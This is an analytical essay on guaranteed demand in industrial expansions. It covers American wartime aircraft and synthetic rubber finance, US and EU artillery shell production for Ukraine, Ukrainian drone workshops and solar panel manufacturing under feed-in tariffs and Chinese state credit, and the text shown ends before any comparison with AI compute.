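# Whether AI compute demand resembles the guaranteed demand behind record industrial expansions

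## American aircraft and synthetic rubber in the Second World War

American factories built about 3,100 aircraft in 1937, most of them small private planes. In 1944 they built more than 96,000 military aircraft, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air force's official history of the war. The US government bought most of that output, paid for most of the plants and stopped other industries from competing for the metal. Demand is guaranteed when a binding promise leaves the producer with little or no loss if ordinary buyers fail to appear, and few such guarantees have gone further than this one. The government took two years to put these measures in place, and they served quite different purposes.

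### Output from 1939 to 1945

| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Floor space at start of year (million sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2,000 | – | 9.5 |
| 1940 | about 6,000 | 3.0x | 13.1 |
| 1941 | about 18,500 | 3.1x | 25.5 |
| 1942 | about 46,900 | 2.5x | – |
| 1943 | about 84,900 | 1.8x | 117.1 |
| 1944 | about 96,300 | 1.1x | 175.0 |
| 1945, to August | about 45,900 | – | 167.4 |

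The annual multiplier is each year's output divided by the previous year's. Floor space is for airframe, engine and propeller plants, as reported in *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in the same official history, The Army Air Forces in World War II. *American war production Arsenal of Democracy aircraft*, a web history that draws on the air force's Statistical Digest, gives a total of 296,000 aircraft from July 1940 to August 1945.

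Counting planes understates the growth, because a four-engined bomber counts the same as a trainer. Between 1940 and 1944 the number of military aircraft that the services accepted rose about 16-fold, while their total airframe weight rose more than 41-fold, so the average airframe became about 2.5 times as heavy. On average, the count about doubled each year and the total weight grew about 2.5-fold. The shift towards heavier aircraft also partly explains why the count was flat in 1944. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) quotes a report by the War Production Board, the agency that ran war industry from January 1942, on how demand for heavy bombers rose sharply that year while the need for training planes fell.

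### Foreign orders, then a standstill

Britain and France started the expansion. Between the spring of 1938 and September 1939 they ordered more than 1,500 American planes, and by September 1940 Britain, which had taken over the French contracts, planned to buy more than 14,000. By February 1941 the two governments had also committed $123 million to extending factories and speeding up production, and their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to build aircraft engines, mostly before the United States enlarged its own programme in June 1940. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, said that without them the country would have had only a small fraction of its aircraft plants. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits the Anglo-French money with bringing forward peak American production by as much as a year.

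The industry invested more than $52 million of private capital in plant and equipment between September 1939 and July 1940, on the prospect of further orders from abroad and at home. But the customers were governments at war, which had to pay cash under the American neutrality law, and the sums were small compared with what followed. By the end of 1940 Britain had nearly run out of means to pay, and the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 replaced its payments with American public money.

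In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, and seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them. By 20 August it had ordered only 343 combat aircraft in a hundred days.

The manufacturers objected to the limit on their profits. On 28 June Congress had lowered the ceiling on profits from aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, when nobody could estimate what mass-produced planes would cost. The companies also said that under existing tax law they would need sixteen to twenty years to write off a new factory. The United States was not yet at war, and if the emergency ended early, they would be left with expensive factories and nobody to sell to. They asked to write the factories off over five years. In October Congress agreed and replaced the profit ceiling with a tax on excess profits.

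So even with money already voted and an urgent need for planes, the US government could not get them ordered until somebody had settled who would pay for an empty factory. The episode is not a clean test of how much that question delayed orders, because manufacturers were also holding out for better profits. They also had British orders as an alternative, which left some of them in no hurry to sign American contracts even after the law had changed.

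### Who would pay for an empty factory

Most wartime aircraft contracts were cost-plus-fixed-fee. As Ilzetzki describes them, the government audited and repaid the manufacturer's costs, then added a fee per aircraft negotiated in advance. A company that had never built a bomber in quantity could misjudge the cost badly without losing money. It also could not earn a bigger fee by running up costs, as it could have under a contract that paid a percentage of cost. But margins were thin. The law limited markups to 4 per cent by the end of the war, officials renegotiated many contracts afterwards, and most aircraft makers earned lower margins than before or after the war.

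These contracts covered the cost of making planes, but not the cost of a factory that outlived its orders. The five-year write-off covered only part of that cost. It let a firm deduct at least 20 per cent of the cost of a new plant from its taxable income each year, up from about 5 per cent, so the tax relief came while the firm had war profits to set it against. The firm still bore the rest of the cost, and if its orders stopped after two years, it could lose heavily on a plant it had paid for itself.

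Many companies and banks would not take even this reduced risk. According to the War Production Board's *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (1944), officials had taken it for granted in the summer of 1940 that private capital could finance the new plant. Public finance ended up doing most of it, by three routes:

- A manufacturer that wanted to own its plant outright could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency left over from the Depression. The debt, and the risk, stayed with the manufacturer.
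- It could borrow from a bank or from the Defense Plant Corporation, an RFC subsidiary, under a contract in which the government promised to pay the full cost of the plant in no more than five annual instalments. The government then took title, unless the manufacturer chose to buy.
- Most commonly, the government built the plant at its own cost, usually through the Defense Plant Corporation, and leased it to a company to run. When the lease ended the government had the plant back.

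The lease was the most complete form of the guarantee, because a company that ran a leased plant had invested almost none of its own money in the building. Higgins Aircraft's plant in New Orleans cost more than $23 million and produced two transport planes before the war ended. The official history lists it among the air force's expensive failures.

By February 1941, federal funding for new aircraft plants was almost ten times private funding. The Army Air Forces in World War II reports that the government provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants from 1940 to 1945, mostly through the Defense Plant Corporation. The journal American Affairs reports that the corporation's investments accounted for 71 per cent of American production of aircraft and aircraft engines and 96 per cent of synthetic rubber production, and that it owned 10 to 12 per cent of the country's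 industrial capacity by the end of the war.

The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, concludes (2020) that private business can keep producing under contract in an emergency, but that the public sector is especially critical for long-term investment. The aircraft record mostly supports this. The exceptions included two wealthy companies that did not depend on aircraft for their income. General Motors' Allison division began a large expansion of its Indianapolis engine works in late 1940 at its own expense, and Chrysler paid for some of its new plant.

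### Moving labour and materials

This finance did not itself supply materials such as aluminium. By 1941 the economy was close to full employment and civilian industry was booming, so a second set of measures had to divert metal, machine tools and workers from other uses. These measures did little to protect manufacturers from loss, because a company with first claim on steel could still end the war with a useless factory.

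Priority ratings were the first method used to allocate materials. They required suppliers to fill higher-rated orders first, which worked as long as few orders had high ratings. The armed services soon gave out high ratings so freely that they meant little. A more basic problem was that ratings didn't limit the total amount ordered, so officials could together promise more steel than the mills would make.

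During 1943 the War Production Board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan for steel, copper and aluminium. Every quarter the Army, the Navy and the other claimant agencies stated how much of each metal their programmes needed. The Board cut these claims to fit the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed shares on to their own suppliers. A subcontractor's order for aluminium sheet was then backed by a share of metal that had been counted in the supply. Priority ratings stayed in use for many other goods, including components.

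The car industry was the largest obstacle to defence production. By its own estimate it had used 18 per cent of the country's steel in 1939, half its rubber and nearly a tenth of its aluminium, and it could outbid defence producers for all of them. In 1940 and 1941 the car makers were having their best years since 1929 and did not want to convert to defence work. Officials concluded that no company would give up its place in the car market unless all its rivals did the same. For a while the government avoided the problem by paying for new factories and tools for the car makers while they went on making cars. In May 1941 it announced a 20 per cent cut in car output for the model year beginning in August, and the companies spent the intervening months stockpiling steel and raising production to new highs.

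After Pearl Harbor, the War Production Board halted all production of passenger cars and light trucks from the end of January 1942. The halt freed materials and meant that no company would lose customers to rivals by converting to war work. By June, about 66 per cent of the industry's machine tools were on war work, although the companies had earlier maintained that only 10 or 15 per cent could be converted. Car firms built well over half of the aircraft engines made between July 1940 and August 1945.

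The government controlled the movement of labour less tightly. It froze wages at their March 1942 levels and usually approved increases only where plants were badly short of workers. The War Manpower Commission tried to steer contracts towards towns with spare labour. Women eventually made up roughly 40 per cent of the aircraft workforce.

Even with money and materials in hand, the lead time from the decision to build to working capacity was long. An assembly plant took an average of 31 months from the start of construction to reach full operation, including 18 months before it produced its first acceptable plane. A new engine plant took 23 months. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane. Production in the first year of the war depended on older factories, many of them enlarged with British and French money.

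### Synthetic rubber

The United States already had an aircraft industry before the war, but in 1939 it made almost no general-purpose synthetic rubber. That year it consumed 591,000 long tons (about 600,000 tonnes) of natural rubber, nearly all of it from South-East Asia. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97 per cent of the supply. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) shows that many planners had foreseen this, and that oil and rubber companies had known for years roughly what a synthetic rubber industry would look like.

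American companies did not build a synthetic rubber industry on their own. In November 1939 Standard Oil of New Jersey took a plan to the Army-Navy Munitions Board and asked for a subsidy or a guaranteed buyer. The board refused to provide public money. Without it, a company's plants would have had to compete with natural rubber at 20 cents a pound or less, and would have been profitable only if there was a war with Japan.

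The decision then fell to Jesse Jones, the Texan banker and businessman who oversaw the RFC. In September 1940 the government's defence advisers recommended spending $50 million on plants with a capacity of about 100,000 long tons a year, and warned Roosevelt that building them would take 18 months. Jones thought the proposal reckless. He asked what $25 million would buy, and in February 1941 he cancelled the programme, saying he would not spend public money on expensive plants except in an extraordinary emergency. In May, under pressure from the Office of Production Management, he agreed to 40,000 tons of capacity. The difficult ingredient was butadiene, a gas with no other commercial use, and nobody had begun to build a plant to make it when the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor.

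After that the target rose to 400,000 long tons a year in January 1942, 600,000 in March, 800,000 in April and 845,000 in September. The government paid about $700 million for 51 plants, which private companies ran on its account. The first large butadiene plant opened in February 1943. By the end of the war the programme had produced about 1.34 million long tons of rubber.

The state's guarantee got the industry built after two years in which the companies would not build without it, but it did not help in choosing what to build. Standard Oil's design made butadiene from petroleum, which suited an oil company thinking about the postwar market. The process was untried at scale, and three of the five petroleum plants on Field's timeline did not open until 1944. The War Production Board added plants that used alcohol, under pressure from farm-state senators and after finding spare distilling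 capacity. These plants were cheaper to build, ran well above their rated capacity, and supplied about three quarters of all the butadiene made by June 1944.

Field also doubts that the programme was the best use of the money. He estimates that buying and storing the same quantity of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million, compared with about $2.2 billion to build the synthetic plants and run them for two years. His estimate holds only if South-East Asian growers would have sold that much more rubber at the old price, and Jones always denied that they would. Field answers that the growers had plenty of spare capacity and that Jones could have threatened them with competition from synthetic rubber.

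### New plant and learning

Popular accounts of the aircraft programme emphasise how producers became more efficient with experience. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. If such gains explain most of the growth in output, the new factories mattered less than their cost suggests.

Ilzetzki has the best data on the question, from monthly reports that every aircraft maker had to file. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, hours worked and floor space in use each grew by a factor of close to 2.5, while the number of aircraft produced grew by a factor of 3.5. From this he estimates that total factor productivity, the output from a given quantity of labour and capital together, rose by about 35 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, extra labour and floor space account for nearly three quarters of the growth in the number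 of planes. When output is measured by weight instead, he puts the productivity gain at roughly 250 per cent, which would make it at least as important as the extra inputs. Measuring by weight probably overstates the gain somewhat, since a big plane need not take proportionally more hours to build than a small one.

His series starts when much of the factory space was already built or under construction. From January 1940 to December 1943, airframe floor space grew more than 11-fold, not far short of the 16-fold rise in the number of planes between 1940 and 1944. The official history also attributes most of the increase to plants and extensions built after 1939. Twelve prewar plants, greatly enlarged, made more than half of the airframe weight between 1940 and 1944, and the new assembly plants made more than 35 per cent.

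It is harder to establish whether large orders cause learning. Older studies plotted productivity against a plant's cumulative output and inferred a learning curve. Ilzetzki shows that the plants that went on to build the most planes were already more productive, as one would expect if the government sent its orders to firms that could deliver. To separate the effect of demand from this selection, he uses shifts in military strategy. When the air force wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, orders rose for every bomber line, regardless of how well any one plant was doing. He therefore predicts each production line's orders from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, and tracks productivity afterwards. One per cent more demand raised output per hour by about a third of a per cent within a year.

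The effect was strongest in plants that were already busy at the start of the war. For the same rise in orders, their gain in output per hour was 60 per cent larger than that of plants with more slack, and their gain in total factor productivity was twice as large. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", and the finding remains in the version the *American Economic Review* published as *Learning by Necessity* (2024). Managers who could not add a shift switched from building planes one at a time to line production, subcontracted more work and tried to limit absenteeism. The study cannot rule out that some other difference between busy and slack plants explains the result, but the result holds after controlling for plant age, the most obvious candidate.

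Aircraft plants were not typical of the economy. Field's 2023 article, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that total factor productivity across manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944. Manufacturers had switched to unfamiliar goods, and shortages such as the rubber famine kept interrupting production. The steep learning curves started from very low productivity. A guarantee that pulls an industry into unfamiliar products therefore funds inefficient early production as well as the later improvement.

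### Growth rates and acceleration

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, uses the wartime cases to estimate how fast factories could respond to a sudden demand for robots. It compares the annual multipliers before and after the shock in each case. The ratios and doubling times in this table follow from the report's figures.

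| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | Ratio | Doubling time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0x | 4.65x | about 4.65 | 5 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks sped up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That factor is the annual growth multiplier after the shock divided by the one before it. American tank output grew much faster than fighter output after the shock, but its ratio is lower because tank output was already growing at 2.57x a year. Synthetic rubber falls far outside the range because its output had been flat before the shock. Its earlier multiplier was therefore 1.0, and its ratio equals its later growth rate of 4.65x a year. At that rate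 production grows a hundredfold in three years, which is possible for an industry that starts with almost no output.

The ratio is hard to apply to an industry that is already growing quickly. Multiplying growth of 1.1x a year by 2.2 gives 2.4x, which is well within the range seen in wartime, but multiplying growth of 3x by 2.2 gives 6.6x, which none of the four cases reached. The ratio also depends on the date chosen for the shock. American aircraft output tripled in 1940 and again in 1941, so dating the shock to Pearl Harbor gives a high growth rate before it and a lower one after it.

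Denain and Rivière caution that wartime governments could use their authority to redirect whole industries. Money alone would not have done what the halt to car production did. But they also say that demand for robots able to do most manual work could be far larger in economic terms than any of these shocks, and they leave open whether the wartime rates are too high or too low as a guide.

### The end of the orders

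The United States had more capacity to make munitions than it needed well before the war ended. By mid-1943 it had a substantial surplus of machine tools, and few companies were working at full capacity. During 1944 the air force cut its programmes, and employment in the aircraft plants under its supervision fell by more than 20 per cent. By the end of the war, some new planes were going straight from the factory to the scrapyard. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the services cancelled most of their remaining orders.

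Peacetime aviation needed only a fraction of the wartime aircraft plant, so much of it became stranded capacity, unable to earn back its cost. The government owned this capacity and sold many of the factories, often for a small part of what they had cost. Willow Run, the huge works near Detroit where Ford had made B-24 bombers, went to the new car company Kaiser-Frazer. The established car makers, some of which had apparently been planning for peace since 1943, went back to making cars, and the prewar aircraft firms kept what was left of the aircraft industry.

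A wartime congressional report, *Investigation of the National Defense Program*, had been more optimistic. It predicted that most war plants could make peacetime goods after some retooling, and that the synthetic rubber plants could be used as they were. The prediction about rubber was correct, because motorists wanted tyres in peacetime too. The plants became the basis of a profitable industry that ran on petroleum, as Standard Oil had intended.

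## Artillery shells for Ukraine since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and the European Union set out to multiply artillery shell production. Governments, which are almost the only buyers of shells, wanted far more than industry could make and paid for much of the new production capacity. But they did not promise to keep buying for as long as the factories would last, and they did not redirect civilian industry to making shells. Output rose, but in the United States it levelled off at well under half the target.

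The shells are 155 mm in diameter, the standard calibre for NATO howitzers. One factory forges and machines the steel body, and another fills it with explosive. Each round also needs propellant, the powder that drives it out of the gun. A shortage at any stage limits the number of finished rounds.

### Targets and output

American factories were making about 14,500 shells a month when the war began, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* gives a monthly rate of more than 28,000 for 2023. Output reached 40,000 around the summer of 2024 and then stalled for nearly a year, as Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*. The Army had set much higher targets. UNITED24 Media lists several, including two from February 2024 for April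 and October 2025.

| Date | Target (shells a month) | Output (shells a month) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | – | about 14,500 |
| 2023 | – | more than 28,000 |
| End of 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | about 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | about 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | – |
| Mid-2026 | 100,000 (postponed) | 36,000 in March |

The last output figure comes from a July 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, quoted in Altman (2026), *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. Either output had fallen since 2025 or the inspector general counted differently from the Army. American production grew about 1.5x a year from the invasion to the summer of 2024, but only about 1.3x a year from the invasion to March 2026. Reaching 100,000 by October 2025 would have required growth of 1.7x a year.

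Europe lacks an equally firm prewar baseline. In March 2023 EU governments agreed to provide Ukraine with a million rounds within twelve months, but this was a delivery target that could be met from existing stocks or from orders meant for other customers. The production target, set a year later, was capacity for 2 million shells a year by the end of 2025, as EUbusiness reported in *EUR 500m for ammunition production to strengthen EU's defence capabilities*.

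Officials and manufacturers disagreed about how many shells Europe could make. In June 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, claimed that European companies would be able to make 1.7 million a year. A senior industry source told RFE/RL that actual capacity was a third of that, and others put it at 500,000 to 600,000, according to the Kyiv Independent. The European Commission replied that its assessment was based on facts and took current investments into account. In February 2026 the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told Interfax-Ukraine that Europe was producing more than two million a year (*Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine*, 2026).

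If the industry sources and Kubilius were both right, European production more than doubled each year between those dates, faster than American production grew over any comparable period of the war. But that growth rate compares anonymous estimates of capacity with a politician's round figure for output.

Denain and Rivière estimate that combined American and EU shell production was roughly flat before the war, then grew 1.7x a year once it began, doubling about every 16 months. That is slower than in any of their Second World War cases. American production grew by less than 1.7x a year on average after the invasion, so the estimate seems to depend on faster growth in Europe, where the figures are weaker.

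### A few years of orders for plants that last decades

According to the inspector general, American stocks fell by more than 3.6 million shells after the war began, mostly through donations to Ukraine. Factories working at the target rate of 100,000 a month could replace them in three years. Peacetime demand would then use only a small share of their capacity. The United States fired about 111,000 shells in training and testing over four years, so a year of peacetime firing would use little more than a week's output. Foreign customers bought nearly 218,000 over the same period. Once stocks were replaced, a factory built for the surge would depend on another war or on governments deciding to hold much larger stocks than before.

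After the Cold War, demand for weapons fell and governments pressed the industry to cut costs, so companies merged and shed spare capacity. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020) observe in *Industrial Mobilization* that keeping unused plant ready for a war is expensive, and that the Pentagon had designed its programmes for efficient peacetime production. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production Surge*, describes a "boom and bust" pattern of American munitions orders, which makes companies reluctant to invest without a concrete order and unable to keep skilled workers when production stops.

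The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, is his clearest example. When Russia invaded, the United States had not bought one for 18 years, and the production line had started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders. Some components were no longer sold, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired.

EU lawmakers accepted the manufacturers' position. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1525* (2023), the Act in Support of Ammunition Production, states that defence companies make substantial investments with their own money only in response to firm orders, because governments control nearly all the demand and decide on exports.

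### What governments offered

The US government mostly dealt with the problem by paying for the plants, as it had in the 1940s. Altair, a Polish defence publication, puts the investment in the shell programme at $4.5 billion, citing the inspector general. The Army spent $469 million on a shell-body factory that General Dynamics owns and runs in Mesquite, Texas. It also put $36 million into a Kansas plant that fills shells, with a planned capacity of 12,000 a month, according to the Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*.

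The Army signed a $635 million contract in August 2025 for a larger complex in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). The price is fixed but can be adjusted for economic changes, so the builder does not carry all the risk of rising costs. The Army chose the company without competition and let work begin before the two sides had settled the final terms.

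Congress also authorized multi-year contracts for munitions, which commit the government to several years of purchases instead of one budget year at a time. Loidolt gives two examples, a three-year deal in 2023 for up to $7 billion of Javelin anti-tank missiles and a 2024 award for guided artillery rockets. Such contracts help companies plan and order parts early, but a factory lasts much longer than three years.

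The EU act offered less, paying up to half of a company's eligible costs for new or modernized capacity and leaving national governments to place the orders. A manufacturer whose orders stopped would still have lost its own share of the investment, so the act alone subsidized capacity but did not guarantee demand. It expired in June 2025.

In March 2024 the Commission shared out €500 million among 31 projects. Eunews (2024) reports what it hoped to add:

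- 10,000 tonnes of powder a year, enough for 1.3 million shells
- 4,300 tonnes of explosives a year, enough for at least 800,000
- 600,000 shell bodies a year

One of the grants, €66.7 million to the Norwegian company Chemring Nobel, was meant to more than double its capacity to make explosives, according to the European Commission (2025).

Some national governments have gone further. In November 2026 the French procurement agency ordered KNDS, a Franco-German arms maker, to raise capacity at one plant from 60,000 to 150,000 shells a year by 2029. It bought 50,000 shells at the same time, as Großwald reported in *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year* (2026). That purchase equals four months of output at the plant's planned capacity.

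European companies did build new capacity. The German manufacturer Rheinmetall opened a plant at Unterlüß that made tens of thousands of shells for Ukraine in less than a year and should be able to make 350,000 a year in 2027, according to УНН's *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. National orders were growing at the same time as the EU act took effect, so it is hard to tell how much of the European increase was due to the act.

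On 27 November 2026 Rheinmetall cut its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's shell plan* (2026). On the same day GAU reported in *Rheinmetall's planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026) that the company's Ukrainian project might close after more than two and a half years without having made a shell. Rheinmetall also lowered its 2030 sales goal, which EconoTimes' *Rheinmetall Cuts 2030 Sales Guidance to €33 Billion–€37 Billion* (2026) attributes to a cancelled warship contract and to delays in military projects and ammunition deliveries. Those reasons concern the whole company, so they do not show whether it cut the shell plan because it expected fewer orders or because it could not expand as fast as it had hoped.

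### Slow contracts and physical limits

The United States signed its first replacement contracts quickly. The Pentagon received emergency money for Stinger missiles on 1 May 2022 and placed an order within 20 days, but it did not expect delivery before mid-2026.

Loidolt compares four missiles and rockets that the government quickly contracted for after the invasion. The Army had been buying Patriot interceptors steadily, and their manufacturer had begun enlarging its factory in 2019. Production of them rose by more than 100 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, production of guided rockets, which had also been bought regularly, rose by 40 per cent. Javelin production, which had been very low, rose by 14 per cent, and Stinger production had to restart almost from nothing. Loidolt concludes that purchases before the crisis explain these differences better than anything the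 government did afterwards. Four cases that were not picked at random cannot prove this, and missiles contain electronics and rocket motors that ordinary shells do not. But his finding suggests that a long commitment matters most before an emergency, when it keeps a production line and its suppliers in working order.

The main American shortfall was in steel shell bodies. Army Times (2026) quotes the inspector general calling them "the limiting factor" for the 100,000 target. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

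| Plant | Planned shell bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

Mesquite accounts for more than half of the gap. The Army ordered the work in November 2022, nine months after the invasion. To save time, it accepted a plan to adapt available machinery that made an older type of shell, rather than wait for new machinery for the current type, which is slightly longer and heavier. Officials called the plan "high-risk, high reward". The company was missing milestones within seven months. The factory opened in May 2024 but never produced a usable part. ProPublica counts eight missed deadlines and quotes a former employee who remembered workers taking turns hitting a machine with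 a sledgehammer. In August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines.

A longer commitment to buy shells would not have made these machines work. The manufacturer had enough money and orders at the outset, because the Army had paid for the plant and wanted everything it could make. The underlying limit on production was the supply of suitable machinery, and the Army's attempt to get around it made matters worse. The Army had also relied on a single new site for almost a third of its planned shell bodies, even though its acquisition chief, Doug Bush, had warned in the U.S. Army's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* that nobody wants one building to be the single point of failure.

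General Dynamics has since agreed to invest its own money in the factory ($200 million, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites). The Army says it will not invest more in the line and expects the shells to go mainly to foreign buyers. The company may expect those sales to repay its investment, but it was also negotiating its way out of a failed contract. Its investment is therefore weak evidence that private firms would have built such plants without public money.

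The four plants were making about 46,000 steel bodies a month while the Army was getting only 36,000 finished rounds, so a lack of bodies cannot fully explain the shortfall. Filling may also have caused delays, since the inspector general found that it had missed its target too, or the two figures may measure different things. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but that capacity will help only if there are enough bodies to fill.

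Explosives and propellant were also a problem. In May 2024 an Army official said that starting up their production was still taking time despite the funding, Roaten reported in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*. A year later, when the target slipped to 2026, an Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. The Commission's grants also aimed to add enough powder for more than twice as many shells as the added shell bodies would allow, which suggests that it considered powder scarcer. Forging capacity took time to build in Europe as well. The German company Diehl did not start pilot production on a new line with two new forging presses until October 2026, according to Großwald's *Diehl Opens a DiNa 155mm Shell-Body Line at Röthenbach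 for Nammo's Round* (2026).

Slow decisions did cause delays elsewhere. The EU passed its act 17 months after the invasion and awarded the main grants eight months after that. The US Army signed the Iowa contract three and a half years into the war. *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements. Earlier orders would have started the wait for presses and explosives plants sooner, so late decisions added to the production delays, and the two are hard to separate. The American plant figures do show that physical and technical failures were enough to miss the target even where the money had arrived early. Europe has no comparable public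 audit, and it remains uncertain how much of the delay there came from late orders and how much from scarce materials.

### Drones from workshops

Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video from an onboard camera, required far less investment in factories than artillery shells did. Denain and Rivière report that production began in small workshops, without conventional factories, and rose to more than two million a year. A workshop that assembles drones by hand has little to lose if orders stop, so its owner has less need for a long-term commitment from the buyer.

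Yet their growth estimate is lower for these drones than for shells. World production grew 1.11x a year before the war and 1.32x a year after it began, doubling about every two and a half years. Growth in Ukraine may have been much faster, since workshops there could hardly have reached such volumes within a few years at 1.32x. The worldwide figure is therefore poor evidence that small workshops expand more slowly than shell factories. Denain and Rivière expect drone makers to respond faster than other robot manufacturers in the first year after a jump in demand, because they do not have to wait for purpose-built factories. At much larger volumes, drone makers would still depend on factories further up the supply chain, especially for propellers and possibly for chips.

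## Solar panels under guaranteed prices and Chinese state credit

From 2000, a German law required grid operators to buy electricity from solar panel owners at a price fixed for twenty years, a much longer commitment than any shell maker has had. Panel manufacturers had no such guarantee and depended on governments continuing to offer good prices for new installations. They still expanded, in China with help from state banks and city governments. World panel output rose more than 600-fold between 2004 and 2024, but manufacturers went through a wave of failures in the early 2010s and have been making heavy losses again since 2024.

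### A fixed price for twenty years

A feed-in tariff is a fixed price, set by law for many years, for electricity from a given source. Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act set a separate rate for each technology, based on its generating costs (IEA, *Renewable Energy Sources Act (Erneuerbare-Energien-Gesetz EEG)*). Grid operators had to connect new installations, enlarge the network where necessary, and pay compensation if they failed to (Clean Energy Wire). They also had to buy the power. Without the law, owners would have had to find a buyer themselves, and most utilities would have turned them away (Energy Transition, *Renewable Energy Act (EEG)*).

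Electricity users paid for this through a surcharge on their bills, which covered the gap between the fixed price and the wholesale price. Energy-intensive industries were exempt. Because the money did not come from the government's budget, parliament did not have to approve it each year, as the US Congress must for most munitions. The surcharge also meant that a rush of new installations automatically raised bills for everyone who paid it.

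If a household pays €40,000 for panels that generate 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and the tariff is 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the panels earn €4,000 a year, or €80,000 over twenty years. Repaying a twenty-year loan for the full cost at 5 per cent interest takes about €3,200 a year, which leaves €800 for upkeep and profit. At a wholesale price of 5 cents, the same panels would earn €500 a year, and no bank would lend against them. With the tariff, a bank knows the price and the buyer in advance, so its main risks are faulty equipment and cloudy weather. McGrane (2010), in *Green Technologies*, gives this certainty as the reason banks found solar projects attractive.

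If the government lowers the rate for new installations to 25 cents, the first household keeps its 40 cents, but a second household would earn only €2,500 a year. That is too little to repay the same loan, so the second household does not buy panels, and the panel maker is left with one sale. Even if the second household did buy, it could choose any manufacturer in the world. The tariff guaranteed demand for electricity from panels already installed, but not for new panels.

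The tariff also made booms likely. If the cost of an installation falls to €30,000 while the tariff stays at 40 cents, loan payments fall to €2,400 a year and the household's margin doubles. Falling panel prices therefore set off a rush to install unless the government cuts the tariff just as fast, and a government that reacts late tends to make a large cut.

### State credit and city governments

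Most of the early demand was in Europe, but Chinese companies built most of the factories. In 2010 the state-owned China Development Bank announced credit of $7.3 billion for Suntech, $5.3 billion for Yingli and $4.4 billion for Trina, three of the largest manufacturers. Ogg (2010) judged in *China Puts Up More Money to Build Solar Capacity* that the total was enough for China to double the world's capacity to make solar wafers and cells.

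These sums overstate what the bank lent. Electricity Forum's *SunTech, Trina Solar sign $11.7 billion loan deals* quotes a description of Suntech's agreement as nonbinding and not tied to specific projects. Bloomberg New Energy Finance later calculated that five solar and wind companies had drawn only $866 million of $29 billion in credit, about 3 per cent, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese renewable companies slow to tap $47 billion credit*. The unused credit lines may still have helped, since other lenders could take them as a sign that the state would back the borrower.

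Other Chinese banks were lending freely too. In November 2008 the government announced a stimulus plan of 4 trillion renminbi and told banks to make credit more available. Yingli said it would receive the equivalent of $878 million from the Bank of China. The finance chief of another manufacturer, Solarfun, told the International Chamber of Commerce that it was "very easy to get money from local banks". City governments competed for factories by offering cheap land and electricity, and sometimes capital. A development company owned by the city of Wuxi put tens of millions of dollars into Suntech, according to Ball in *China's Solar-Panel Boom and Bust*.

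Cheap credit lowered the cost of building a factory, but the manufacturer still owed the debt if the factory sat idle. Formally, this support was weaker than the American leases of wartime aircraft plants. In practice, cities and state banks often stepped in to help, as the failures of the 2010s showed.

### Growth from 2004 to 2025

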